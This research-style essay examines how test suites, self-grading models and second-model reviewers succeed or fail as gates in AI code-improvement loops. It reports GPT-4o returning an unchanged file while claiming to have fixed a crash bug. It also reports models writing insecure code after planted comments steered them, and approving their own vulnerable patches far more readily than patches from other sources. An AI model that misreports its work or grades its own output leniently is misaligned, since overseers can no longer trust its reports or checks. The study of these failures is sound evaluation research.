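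The suites missed these errors because many of the original commits had added no test for what they fixed. An old suite checks that everything else still works, so a model that returns the file unchanged will pass it. GPT-4o did this with a bug that could crash a hash table, and stated that it had fixed the problem. A gate that only requires all tests to pass would accept that candidate. A greedy gate would reject it because its score ties with the incumbent's, but would reject a real fix for the same reason. The remedy is to write, before the proposer starts, a test that fails on the incumbent.

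The models were weak by current standards and could not run the tests or revise their work, so we can infer little about today's agents from their success rates. The inspectors' perfect agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they were judging whether a known bug was gone, which is easier than judging whether a maintainer should merge the change.

A test suite that checks the fix may still miss damage elsewhere. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original fix touched. Wu and colleagues report that 68 of 877 patches that had passed the benchmark failed when researchers ran all the projects' tests. The same researchers generated further tests, which showed that 260 of the patches behaved differently from the human fix. They inspected 77 of those and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They were uncertain about the other 51 because the requirements did not make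 clear which behaviour was right.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. Of the 138, 59.4% had serious flaws: 35.5% had tests that enforced one particular way of writing the fix, 18.8% had tests for behaviour not specified in the description, and 5.1% had other faults.

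One issue in the largest group comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Users wanted class diagrams to show the type information in their programs. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import that function by name. The issue doesn't mention this name, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails before the tests check any results.

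Tests that require exact strings cause the same problem. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, cite an issue from Django, a web framework, in which a date field crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The test requires the field to return "0-0-0". A fix that returns what the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

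Tests for unrequested behaviour usually come from pull requests that did several things at once. One pull request to SymPy, an algebra library, fixed three issues with the function `nthroot_mod`. The benchmark's description covers only the third issue, but its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

A test can also be wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task from a project called flipt, whose "is not one of" operator mistakenly behaved like "is one of". The benchmark copied the tests from before the project fixed the bug. They expect the operator to return "false" when checking whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, so a correct implementation fails.

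In its July 2026 audit, OpenAI traced such faults to the way open-source projects work. Developers write a pull request's tests to confirm one specific change, often after a long discussion that isn't included in the issue text, and don't intend them as a neutral standard for every possible solution. A loop that reuses a project's existing tests has the same problem.

Overly strict tests can also favour a proposer for what it remembers rather than how well it programs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, although the task description did not. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the name from a later version of Django, and an equally good programmer without that memory would have failed.

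The July audit covered all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents with access to the code investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher then judged 200 of them to be broken (27.4% of the total). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

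That 30% includes tasks with misleading descriptions and tasks whose tests are too weak, so it is not a rate of false rejection. The engineers named weak tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%.

### Why the estimates differ

METR made a small check of its own for false rejections. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue, or 3.7%. Other estimates are far higher:

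| Source | Benchmark | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Verified | 138 problems that o3 often failed | 59.4% flawed |
| METR | Verified | 27 issues with a failed patch | 3.7% had a valid patch rejected |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | All 500 tasks | 23% had overly strict tests |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Pro | All 731 public tasks | 35% had overly strict tests |
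| OpenAI, July 2026 | Pro | All 731 public tasks | About 30% broken, for any reason |

OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the problems it audited, or 59.4%, but it audited only often-failed problems, so that rate is too high for the whole benchmark. At least 16% of all 500 problems are flawed, though. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) had estimated 5% to 10%. They inspected 40 problems that none of five leading systems could solve, found 14 invalid, and assumed that problems most systems solved were fine.

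METR's sample is too small to contradict the higher figures. With one case in 27, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 19%, and METR did not choose the patches at random. METR's standard was also harder to meet, because its maintainers judged whether they would merge a particular patch, while OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests would reject functionally correct code. The maintainers turned down a third of the human patches, so they would have turned down some working AI patches too.

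The two checks also measure different things. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` is flawed whatever the models submit, but it causes a false rejection only when someone submits a correct fix that doesn't use it. Aggarwal and Hu tried to connect the two measures. They had two language models read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both judged that some reasonable fix would fail. On tasks that people had already classified, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests in Verified and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed.

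Some of those patches are surely wrong, because loosening any test lets more through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. One of the loosened tests for a flagged task would accept an incorrect file path if it contained "pylint". The 61% is therefore an upper limit, but it is still far higher than one in 27.

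The strength of the systems probably explains much of the remaining difference. METR's patches came from 2024 and 2025 models, while the patches Aggarwal and Hu regraded came from the 30 best systems on the leaderboard. If 20 of 100 tasks have tests that reject every ordinary correct fix, a model that writes correct fixes for half of all tasks fails 60 tasks, 10 of them (17%) with correct code. A model that writes correct fixes for 95% fails only 24, 19 of them (79%) with correct code.

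An improvement loop with a good proposer is closer to the second case, so the discarded candidates are worth reading too. If several different candidates fail the same test, a developer should check that test against the specification before concluding that the proposer can't solve the problem.

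## Why does a system misjudge code it wrote itself?

Because tests leave gaps, many loops also ask a model to grade a change or to write new tests for it. The cheapest choice is the model that wrote the change, since it already has the task and the code in its conversation. A same-system grader is that model or a close relative, such as another version from the same developer. It can be too generous for three different reasons:

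| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Does hiding the author remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Style preference | The grader chooses code that looks like its own | Yes, if the code's style no longer gives the author away |
| Leniency | The grader rates a change higher when it appears as the grader's own earlier work | Largely, if the grading happens in a new conversation |
| Shared error | The author and the grader misunderstand the task in the same way | No |

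Hiding who wrote the code doesn't remove errors that the writer and the reviewer share. Suppose a model takes "sort this list" to mean "return each value once, in order" and writes a function that drops repeated numbers. A second copy of the model then grades the code in a new conversation, with no author's name and no recognisable style. It reads the task the same way, so it accepts 1, 2 as the right answer for 2, 2, 1 and would approve the code whoever wrote it.

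One possible explanation, from online discussion of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), is that a model grading an answer in effect answers the question itself and compares the two. Two copies of one model give more similar answers than two different models do, so they agree more often, including when they are wrong. If the model that writes the code and the model that grades it each misread 10% of tasks independently, both misread the same task only 1% of the time. If the grader instead misreads 80% of the tasks that the writer misread, that rises to 8%.

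### Leniency towards a model's own earlier work

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as reviewers of code and other actions. The title refers to a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears to be the model's own. To measure this, they kept the action the same and changed how the prompt presented it. In the baseline, the user's message in a new conversation included a code patch. In the "previous turn" format, the patch appeared in the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

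In the code-approval experiment, the researchers planted fake maintainer comments in the source files of SWE-bench problems to steer the model towards insecure code, such as unsafe database queries. They kept only the cases in which the model followed the comment, so every patch contained a vulnerability and should have been rejected. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the model's own work. The effect was especially large in the previous-turn format.

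Since every patch in that experiment was bad, it can't show whether leniency also makes a reviewer worse at telling good patches from bad ones. A second experiment, on ordinary bug fixes, shows that it does. The researchers used the benchmark's tests to label each patch as right or wrong, then calculated the AUROC of the ratings, which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. It was 0.99 in a new conversation, but fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, where the reviewer was rating its own visible work. Ratings rose most for incorrect patches, so a developer can't correct the bias just by raising the pass mark, as they could if all ratings had risen equally.

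OpenAI's audits found that the benchmark's tests sometimes reject correct code. This probably doesn't explain the difference, because the same tests labelled the patches in every format.

The researchers also varied the stated author. In a new conversation, they told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. By contrast, models rated the insecure patch as much safer when it appeared in their own earlier turn. Anthropic's tests also suggest that the stated author matters little for its newer models. According to *Section 4b*, which summarizes part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, telling that model or Claude Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript changed the grade it gave by less than 0.2 points out of 10.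 The effect was larger for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Starting a new conversation therefore reduces the bias much more than deleting the author's name from the grading prompt, which has little effect.

Position alone doesn't explain the leniency, though. The effect was much weaker, and often disappeared, when the patch in the reviewer's earlier turn came from another model. Checking a reviewer on a fixed set of examples from elsewhere can therefore mislead a developer. In the same-turn format, the AUROC was 0.99 on patches from elsewhere and 0.89 on the reviewer's own, so such a check would have missed the problem.

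The cause is unknown. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to people's habit of defending choices they have already made, but giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently reduce it. They didn't test the long sessions in which coding agents usually work. The remedy, asking for the grade in a new conversation, takes little computation. A follow-up question takes even less because it reuses computation from the conversation so far, but it makes the model a worse reviewer.

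### Preference for one's own style

Style preference matters when a grader compares two programs by different authors. This happens mainly in the early rounds of a loop, when the current version is human code and the candidate comes from the model. Once the model has rewritten most of the code, both versions share its style and the style advantage should largely cancel out.

Panickssery and her co-authors found that models preferred their own text to text by people and by other models. According to *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026), GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time without special training. The preference grew as training made models better at recognising their own text, which looked like evidence that models favour text because they recognise it.

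Later studies tried to separate bias from merit, since a model that writes better answers is right to prefer them. They looked at questions where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, so choosing its own was clearly a mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that these are also the questions the judge couldn't solve. A judge that can't solve a question may guess between the two answers, and will then pick the wrong one about half the time, whoever wrote it.

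Their test swaps the judge's wrong answer for another model's wrong answer to the same question and keeps the right answer as the rival. Let *s*(own) be the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer, and *s*(other) the probability that it votes for the other model's wrong answer. The part that reflects authorship is

*s*(own) − *s*(other).

Across 16 models and nine datasets, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. The 11 judges that compared short Python programs voted for their own wrong program 33% of the time on average, but only about 4 percentage points of that remained after the swap. The remainder was statistically significant for seven of the 11 judges and reached 10 points for the largest Qwen model. When the researchers repeated the 2024 experiments on news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior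 summary than for another model's.

The test supports the reply well because it changes the author but keeps the difficulty of the question the same. The main doubt is whether the two wrong answers are equally wrong. The conclusion held when the swaps were restricted to the same wrong answer, and separately to models of similar ability. But most of the judges were open models that newer ones have since overtaken, and the larger judges tended to keep more of their bias, so the result may not carry over to today's strongest models.

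Barkhordar and Thapa looked at code alone and also found little self-preference. They had several models judge pairs of short Python programs without telling them who had written each one. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over one by DeepSeek-V3 in 75.2% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a neutral judge, chose Haiku's program in 63.4% of the same pairs, leaving a gap of 11.8 points that might be self-preference. Most of that gap seems to come from a preference for documented code. Haiku writes a docstring, a short description inside the function, in nearly all its programs, and it also tended to choose the documented program when neither was its own.

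The researchers then stripped out comments, docstrings and type annotations and gave the local variables neutral names. The programs still passed the same tests, but Haiku's figure fell from 11.8 points to −1.1. The models could barely recognise their own code in any case. When shown one program at a time and asked whether they had written it, their accuracy was 49% to 58% (chance is 50%), adjusted for how readily each model said yes.

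This is hard to reconcile with the leniency, which was strongest when the model really had written the patch. A difference in how a model responds to text it was likely to produce could explain this, since the model may respond differently without being able to report that it wrote the text. The programs were also only 7 to 20 lines long on average, which gave the models little to recognise. *The Quiet Bundling* tested two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, inside their companies' coding tools, and neither rated its own company's code more favourably.

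Style preference in a gate is usually small and easy to remove. But if most apparent self-preference is really poor judgement on hard tasks, renaming variables won't help much, because a judge that votes for a wrong program a third of the time is a bad gate whoever wrote the program.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

Tests written by a model still depend on its judgment, even though they look more objective than a grade, because the model has to decide what the right output is. If it decides by reading the code, it may copy the code's mistakes into the tests.

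Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, give an example from Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. The function `StringUtils.equals` should report whether two pieces of text are the same. Java can hold text in several types of object, including `String` and `StringBuilder`, and the function should ignore that difference. The correct version does so by calling `regionMatches`, which compares the characters. The buggy version uses the `String` type's own comparison, which returns false whenever the other object isn't also a `String`. In outline:

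```java
// correct version: compares the characters
return regionMatches(text1, text2);

// buggy version: false if the types differ
return text1.equals(text2);

// test that a model wrote after seeing the buggy version
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

The test asserts that "abc" and "abc" are different, so it passes on the buggy code and fails on the correct code. In a loop, the test would also block later repairs. Once it joined the suite, the gate would reject any candidate that fixed the function.

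The researchers measured how often this happens on 318 Java methods with real bugs, using 11 models. They gave the models either the buggy or the fixed version of each method, asked for tests, and ran every test on both versions:

| Tests written from | Share that assert the bug | Share that catch the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Most tests neither asserted the buggy behaviour nor exposed it, often because they checked behaviour that the bug didn't affect. But tests written from buggy code were more likely to assert the bug than to expose it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, wrote more tests that asserted the bug than other models did. The models that caught the most bugs when given correct code also asserted the most bugs when given faulty code. Skill at reading code seems to help a model work out what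 the code does, whether or not that is what it should do.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied the order of coding and testing. Five models wrote ten programs each for every task in three sets of Python problems. The researchers kept only faulty programs, dropped those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task. They then had the same model write tests, either in the conversation in which it had written the program or in a new one that contained only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

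Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, against 25% for tests written from the description alone. The gap held for all five models. Detection still fell by 13.2 points on average when the researchers gave the model the description and the faulty code in a new conversation, with nothing to suggest that the code was its own, so leniency toward its own code is probably not the main cause. The description added little once the code was visible, so the models seem to have treated the code as the specification.

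Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't close the gap, even though the checking procedure nearly doubled the number of tests that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote. Line coverage, the usual measure of a test suite, wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it was about 97% in both cases. Many tests used an input that triggered the fault but expected the wrong output.

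Hiding the code raised detection only to 25%. The researchers chose difficult faults and mostly small models, so the rate for ordinary bugs should be higher. Still, some of the remaining misses are probably shared errors, where the model misreads the description the same way when writing the tests as when writing the program.

A written statement of the intended behaviour helps with both problems. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports that a tester without a specification misses faults and invents expected values, and recommends a short list of rules with one check for each. Where no specification exists, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had the model describe what the method was meant to do, then write tests from the description without seeing the code. The number of methods with at least one test that caught the bug rose from 45 to 73 of the 318. Showing the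 description next to the buggy code raised it only to 52. Because the model has to infer the description from the faulty code, it sometimes carries the bug over.

An error shared by a code's author and its grader is hardest to remove when neither the code nor the description reveals the rule. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) asked Claude to review functions with planted bugs and no specification. Claude caught textbook mistakes, such as off-by-one errors, every time. Another function calculated an aircraft's required fuel reserve, which is 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft, but the planted bug swapped the two figures. In all five runs, Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule and approved the code. The experiment had only a handful of functions, and other models had helped design this one, so it shows that a grader can hold the same wrong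 belief as the code, but not how often an author and its grader share one. Google's Gemini caught the swap in every run, but all four reviewers missed an error in a medical coding rule, so using a different model as the grader only partly solves the problem.

A capable model with a precise specification may avoid shared error and still judge its own work poorly. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services from written requirements, five times each. All 15 programs were correct, but the model's own tests detected only 85% of 46 faults that the researchers had planted in reference versions of the services. For instance, a payment request carries a key so that sending it twice doesn't charge the customer twice, and the key has to be tied to the user. The model implemented this correctly in every run but never tested it. A later change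 that tied the key to a single login session would have passed all its tests, and in an improvement loop such a change could come as early as the next round.

### Models retrained on code they approved

So far the model has stayed fixed while the code changed. Some systems also train the model on its accepted output, so grading mistakes can affect how the next version writes and grades code. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) studies this loop with a theorem and experiments.

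Let *p*(*c*|*x*) be the probability that the model writes program *c* for task *x*, and let *r*(*x*, *c*) be the probability that the gate accepts it. Among accepted programs, the share that are *c* is then

*q*(*c*|*x*) = *p*(*c*|*x*) × *r*(*x*, *c*) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is the overall acceptance rate for the task. The next model learns to imitate *q*. With an external gate, such as a compiler, *r* is a fixed rule. With a self-gate, the model supplies *r* too, so the rule can change whenever the model does.

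The theorem assumes self-confirming acceptance, meaning that for any given task, the model accepts every program it is likely to write with the same probability, κ(*x*). The overall acceptance rate *Z*(*x*) is then also κ(*x*), the two cancel, and *q* equals *p*. The gate has no effect on the training data, so the loop is the same as one with no gate.

For example, suppose that 30% of a model's programs for a task are correct. If the gate accepts 90% of both the correct and the faulty programs, 30% of the accepted programs are correct. The share is the same if the gate accepts 10% of both, because rejecting more programs helps only if the gate rejects a larger fraction of the faulty ones than of the correct ones. If it accepts 90% of the correct programs and 30% of the faulty ones, the correct share rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.21), or 56%.

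The proof is short because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem doesn't show that a self-gate will reach this state, or that the model gets worse if it does. A model that imitated its own output perfectly would stay the same, so any decline has to come from elsewhere, such as errors in training or a limited sample of programs. A second proven result is more hopeful. If the self-gate's acceptance probabilities always stay within ε of an external reviewer's, and that reviewer accepts at least a share *z* > ε of the programs for each task, the two distributions of accepted programs differ by at most 2ε/*z*. This difference is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. The bound is loose for a strict reviewer, because *z* is then small.

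In the experiments, four small coding models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters each went through five rounds. In each round, the model wrote programs, a gate chose 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model further on those. They compared no gate with two external gates, which required either that the code compile or that it meet fixed limits on length and repetition. They also tried two self-gates. One kept the quarter of the programs that the model found least surprising, and the other the quarter that the model scored highest as "good" rather than "bad". The table gives pass rates on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, with the better gate of each type:

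| Model | Before | No gate | External gate | Self-gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama (7B) | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended far below its starting point under every gate, and the self-gate did best for three of the four models. On a second problem set, MBPP+, the same self-gates beat the external ones for only two models, and two models did best with no gate.

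Other measurements fit the theorem better. In the fifth round, 32.0% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder's self-gate accepted ran without error, compared with 33.4% with no gate and 89.8% with the compiler as the gate. By this measure the self-gate was no better than having no gate, even though it rejected three quarters of the programs. The "good or bad" gate also gave accepted programs higher scores over the rounds while the models' results fell.

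Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining requires external checks. Their results show that a self-gate can stop working, but not that external checks would be enough, because the external gates failed too. Those gates were also weak, since neither ran the programs against tests, and wrong code could pass if it compiled or was the right length. The models are also far smaller than those now in use, so we can't infer much about current systems from the size of the decline.

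A developer can check for self-confirming acceptance by giving the gate programs the model wrote, some that passed independent tests and some that failed. If the gate accepts both groups at about the same rate, it isn't filtering for correctness. The programs should be the model's own because the experiments on leniency showed that a grader can seem reliable on other authors' code and still misjudge code it wrote itself.

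## Does a separate reviewer judge better?

Reviewing in a new conversation removes much of a model's leniency towards its own code, but the reviewer still has the same training as the author and may misread the task in the same way. Many developers therefore give the review to a different model. How much this helps depends on what the two models have in common and how well the reviewer reviews code, and most experiments change both at once.

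### What can separate a reviewer from the author

Song Tae-Eun (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, breaks independence into parts that a developer can vary:

| Change | What it removes |
|---|---|
| New session | The conversation in which the author wrote the code |
| Single pass | The reviewer's findings from an earlier round |
| Withheld requirements | The request that the author worked from |
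| Separate role | A subordinate position that might lead the reviewer to defer to the author |
| Different model | The author's weights, the numbers a model learns in training |
| Different developer | Some of the shared training data and methods |

Song counts a change of developer as part of a change of model, but two models from one company probably have more in common than two from different companies.

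Withholding the requirements from the reviewer can help or hurt. A reviewer that never sees the instruction "sort this list" can't repeat the author's misreading of it, but it also can't tell that a function that drops repeated numbers is wrong.

### 900 reviews of 150 planted errors

Song tested these changes on 30 short pieces written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. The same model planted five errors in each piece. Each of ten kinds of reviewer checked every piece three times, for 900 reviews in total. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors and calculated F1, a score that combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were planted errors.

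| Reviewer | F1 with the original request | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 27.1% | not tested |
| Claude, second review in the same conversation | 21.7% | not tested |
| Claude, new session | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over Claude in a new session without the request was not significant, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. Only the repeated review in the same conversation did significantly worse than the new session.

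The argument for using a second model is that it finds errors the first one misses. In the first run without the request, Claude in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two Claude reviews in separate new sessions together found 64, or 42.7%. The 14-point difference was significant, with a 95% interval of 6.7 to 22 points.

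But GPT-5.4 alone had found as many errors as the two Claude reviews together, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces where no review had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be chance.

Weaker evidence suggests that a different model also finds different errors. Even two reviews by the same model differ somewhat, so the comparison needs a baseline from one model reviewing twice. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), two models reviewing the same change each found problems that the other missed, but without this baseline, the difference could have been ordinary variation between runs. In Song's comparison, which included the baseline, two Claude sessions shared 52% of their combined findings,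 compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Using another model had the clearest advantage on the tutorials. On code, Claude in a new session had the highest F1, 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. Song didn't test these differences for significance, but they give little support to the idea that an improvement loop for code needs a second model.

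The experiment has serious weaknesses, many of which Song points out. A single author ran it and reused same-model reviews from earlier work, whose records contain no raw model output. Song discarded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The remaining same-model records are unverified. Claude's three runs in new sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline figure of 56.7% uses the best run. Other pairings of runs gave 44.7% to 56.7% for the mixed pair and 30.0% to 42.7% for two Claude reviews.

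The matching program may also have favoured some reviewers, because it looked for Korean keywords and Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English in the run that produced the main result. The experiment had only one model at each level of ability, so it can't separate the effect of a reviewer's skill from that of its difference from the author.

### When the reviewer is weaker than the author

A clearer test of ability has two models swap the roles of writer and reviewer. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then review their own solutions and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run code, and had to return a final program, which could be the unchanged draft.

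| Author | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Review by a different model helped when the stronger model reviewed the weaker one's drafts and hurt when the roles were reversed. GPT-5.5 also gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own drafts, so review can help without a second model. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Opus had already checked its work while writing, since it took more than twice as long per problem. That would leave little for a reviewer to find.

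Some of the harm probably comes from requiring the reviewer to return a program. A reviewer that can't simply approve or reject a draft may rewrite code that was fine. On one problem, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding medians with a new one that failed the tests. Some of the benefit was superficial. In one case, Opus fixed a draft just by removing formatting marks that had kept the evaluator from reading it. The study covers one pair of models on short, self-contained problems, but the lesson for a loop is fairly general. A reviewer that rewrites code acts as a second proposer, so the gate should compare its version with the draft before keeping either.

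### Reviewers that resemble the author

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, looked at many more pairs. They used 37 open models and nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic, puzzles and factual knowledge, but no programming. One model, the solver, answered a question and another, the verifier, judged the answer right or wrong. They measured the benefit as

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

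The gain is zero if the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, as a self-confirming gate does.

Gains were smallest when a model verified its own answers, larger when the verifier was another model of the same family (such as a bigger version), and largest when it came from a different family. Verifiers accepted wrong answers more readily when their own written solutions were more similar to the solver's, both within families and across them.

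Part of the difference in gains arises simply because a strong model checking itself has little room to improve. If a solver is right 90% of the time, no verifier can add more than 10 points. This limit doesn't affect how often verifiers accept wrong answers, so the similarity result is more convincing. It is still a correlation, and the models had 72 billion parameters or fewer and were much weaker than today's best.

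Training models to reason reduced the gain from self-verification but increased the gain from verification by a model from another family. Reasoning models already check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. This fits Xiang and colleagues' guess about Opus. Verifiers also helped more with mathematics and logic, where checking an answer can be easier than finding it, than with factual recall, where checking takes the same knowledge as answering. Claude's swapping of the fuel-reserve figures in Zietsman's experiment was a recall error.

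### What correlated errors cost

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the faults in a set of changes, and a gate rejects a change if either reviewer objects. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the faults. If they always miss the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing and the pair misses 30%. In between, with a correlation ρ between their misses, the share that both miss is

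0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.09 + 0.21ρ.

Song's data give a rough idea of a realistic correlation. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they both missed 65, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. With that correlation, the pair in the example would miss 15.5% of the faults. A second reviewer would still roughly halve the misses, but a developer who assumed independence would expect far fewer.

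Reviewers can have correlated errors even if they have no training in common, because some faults are harder to see than others. If two reviewers each miss 90% of the hardest fifth of the faults and 15% of the rest, each misses 30% overall. Even if their judgments on any given fault are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.15² = 18% of the faults, compared with 9% if their errors were uncorrelated.

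Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote on the output. The calculated reliability holds only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs.

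Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, while only about 126 such cases would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Several programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results at limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear in both cases, so ambiguity doesn't explain the shared faults.

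Supporters of N-version programming disputed Knight and Leveson's work, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had already warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that the method was useless. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton partially replicated the experiment with a different problem and also found that the versions did not fail independently, but he showed that several versions can still be more reliable than one.

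Language models have the same difficulty, and using a reviewer from a different developer only partly solves it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same developer agreed more, but so did accurate models, even those from different developers. The most capable reviewers from rival companies may therefore also make the most similar mistakes.

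Polling more models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, worse than the best single model (90.5%), because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the effect, since a tempting wrong option attracts every model. Code can go wrong in many more ways, but models' failures still overlap. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, in effect repeated the 1986 experiment with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. Programs by different models failed on the same tests less often than programs by one model, but far more often than independence predicts. Majority votes among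 five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible improvement. Model diversity therefore seems worth having for code, though it helps much less than it would if failures were independent.

### Reviewers that condemn correct code

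A shared error can also make a reviewer too harsh. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers and found that a judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. In a gate, this causes false rejections, mostly of changes the reviewer doesn't understand.

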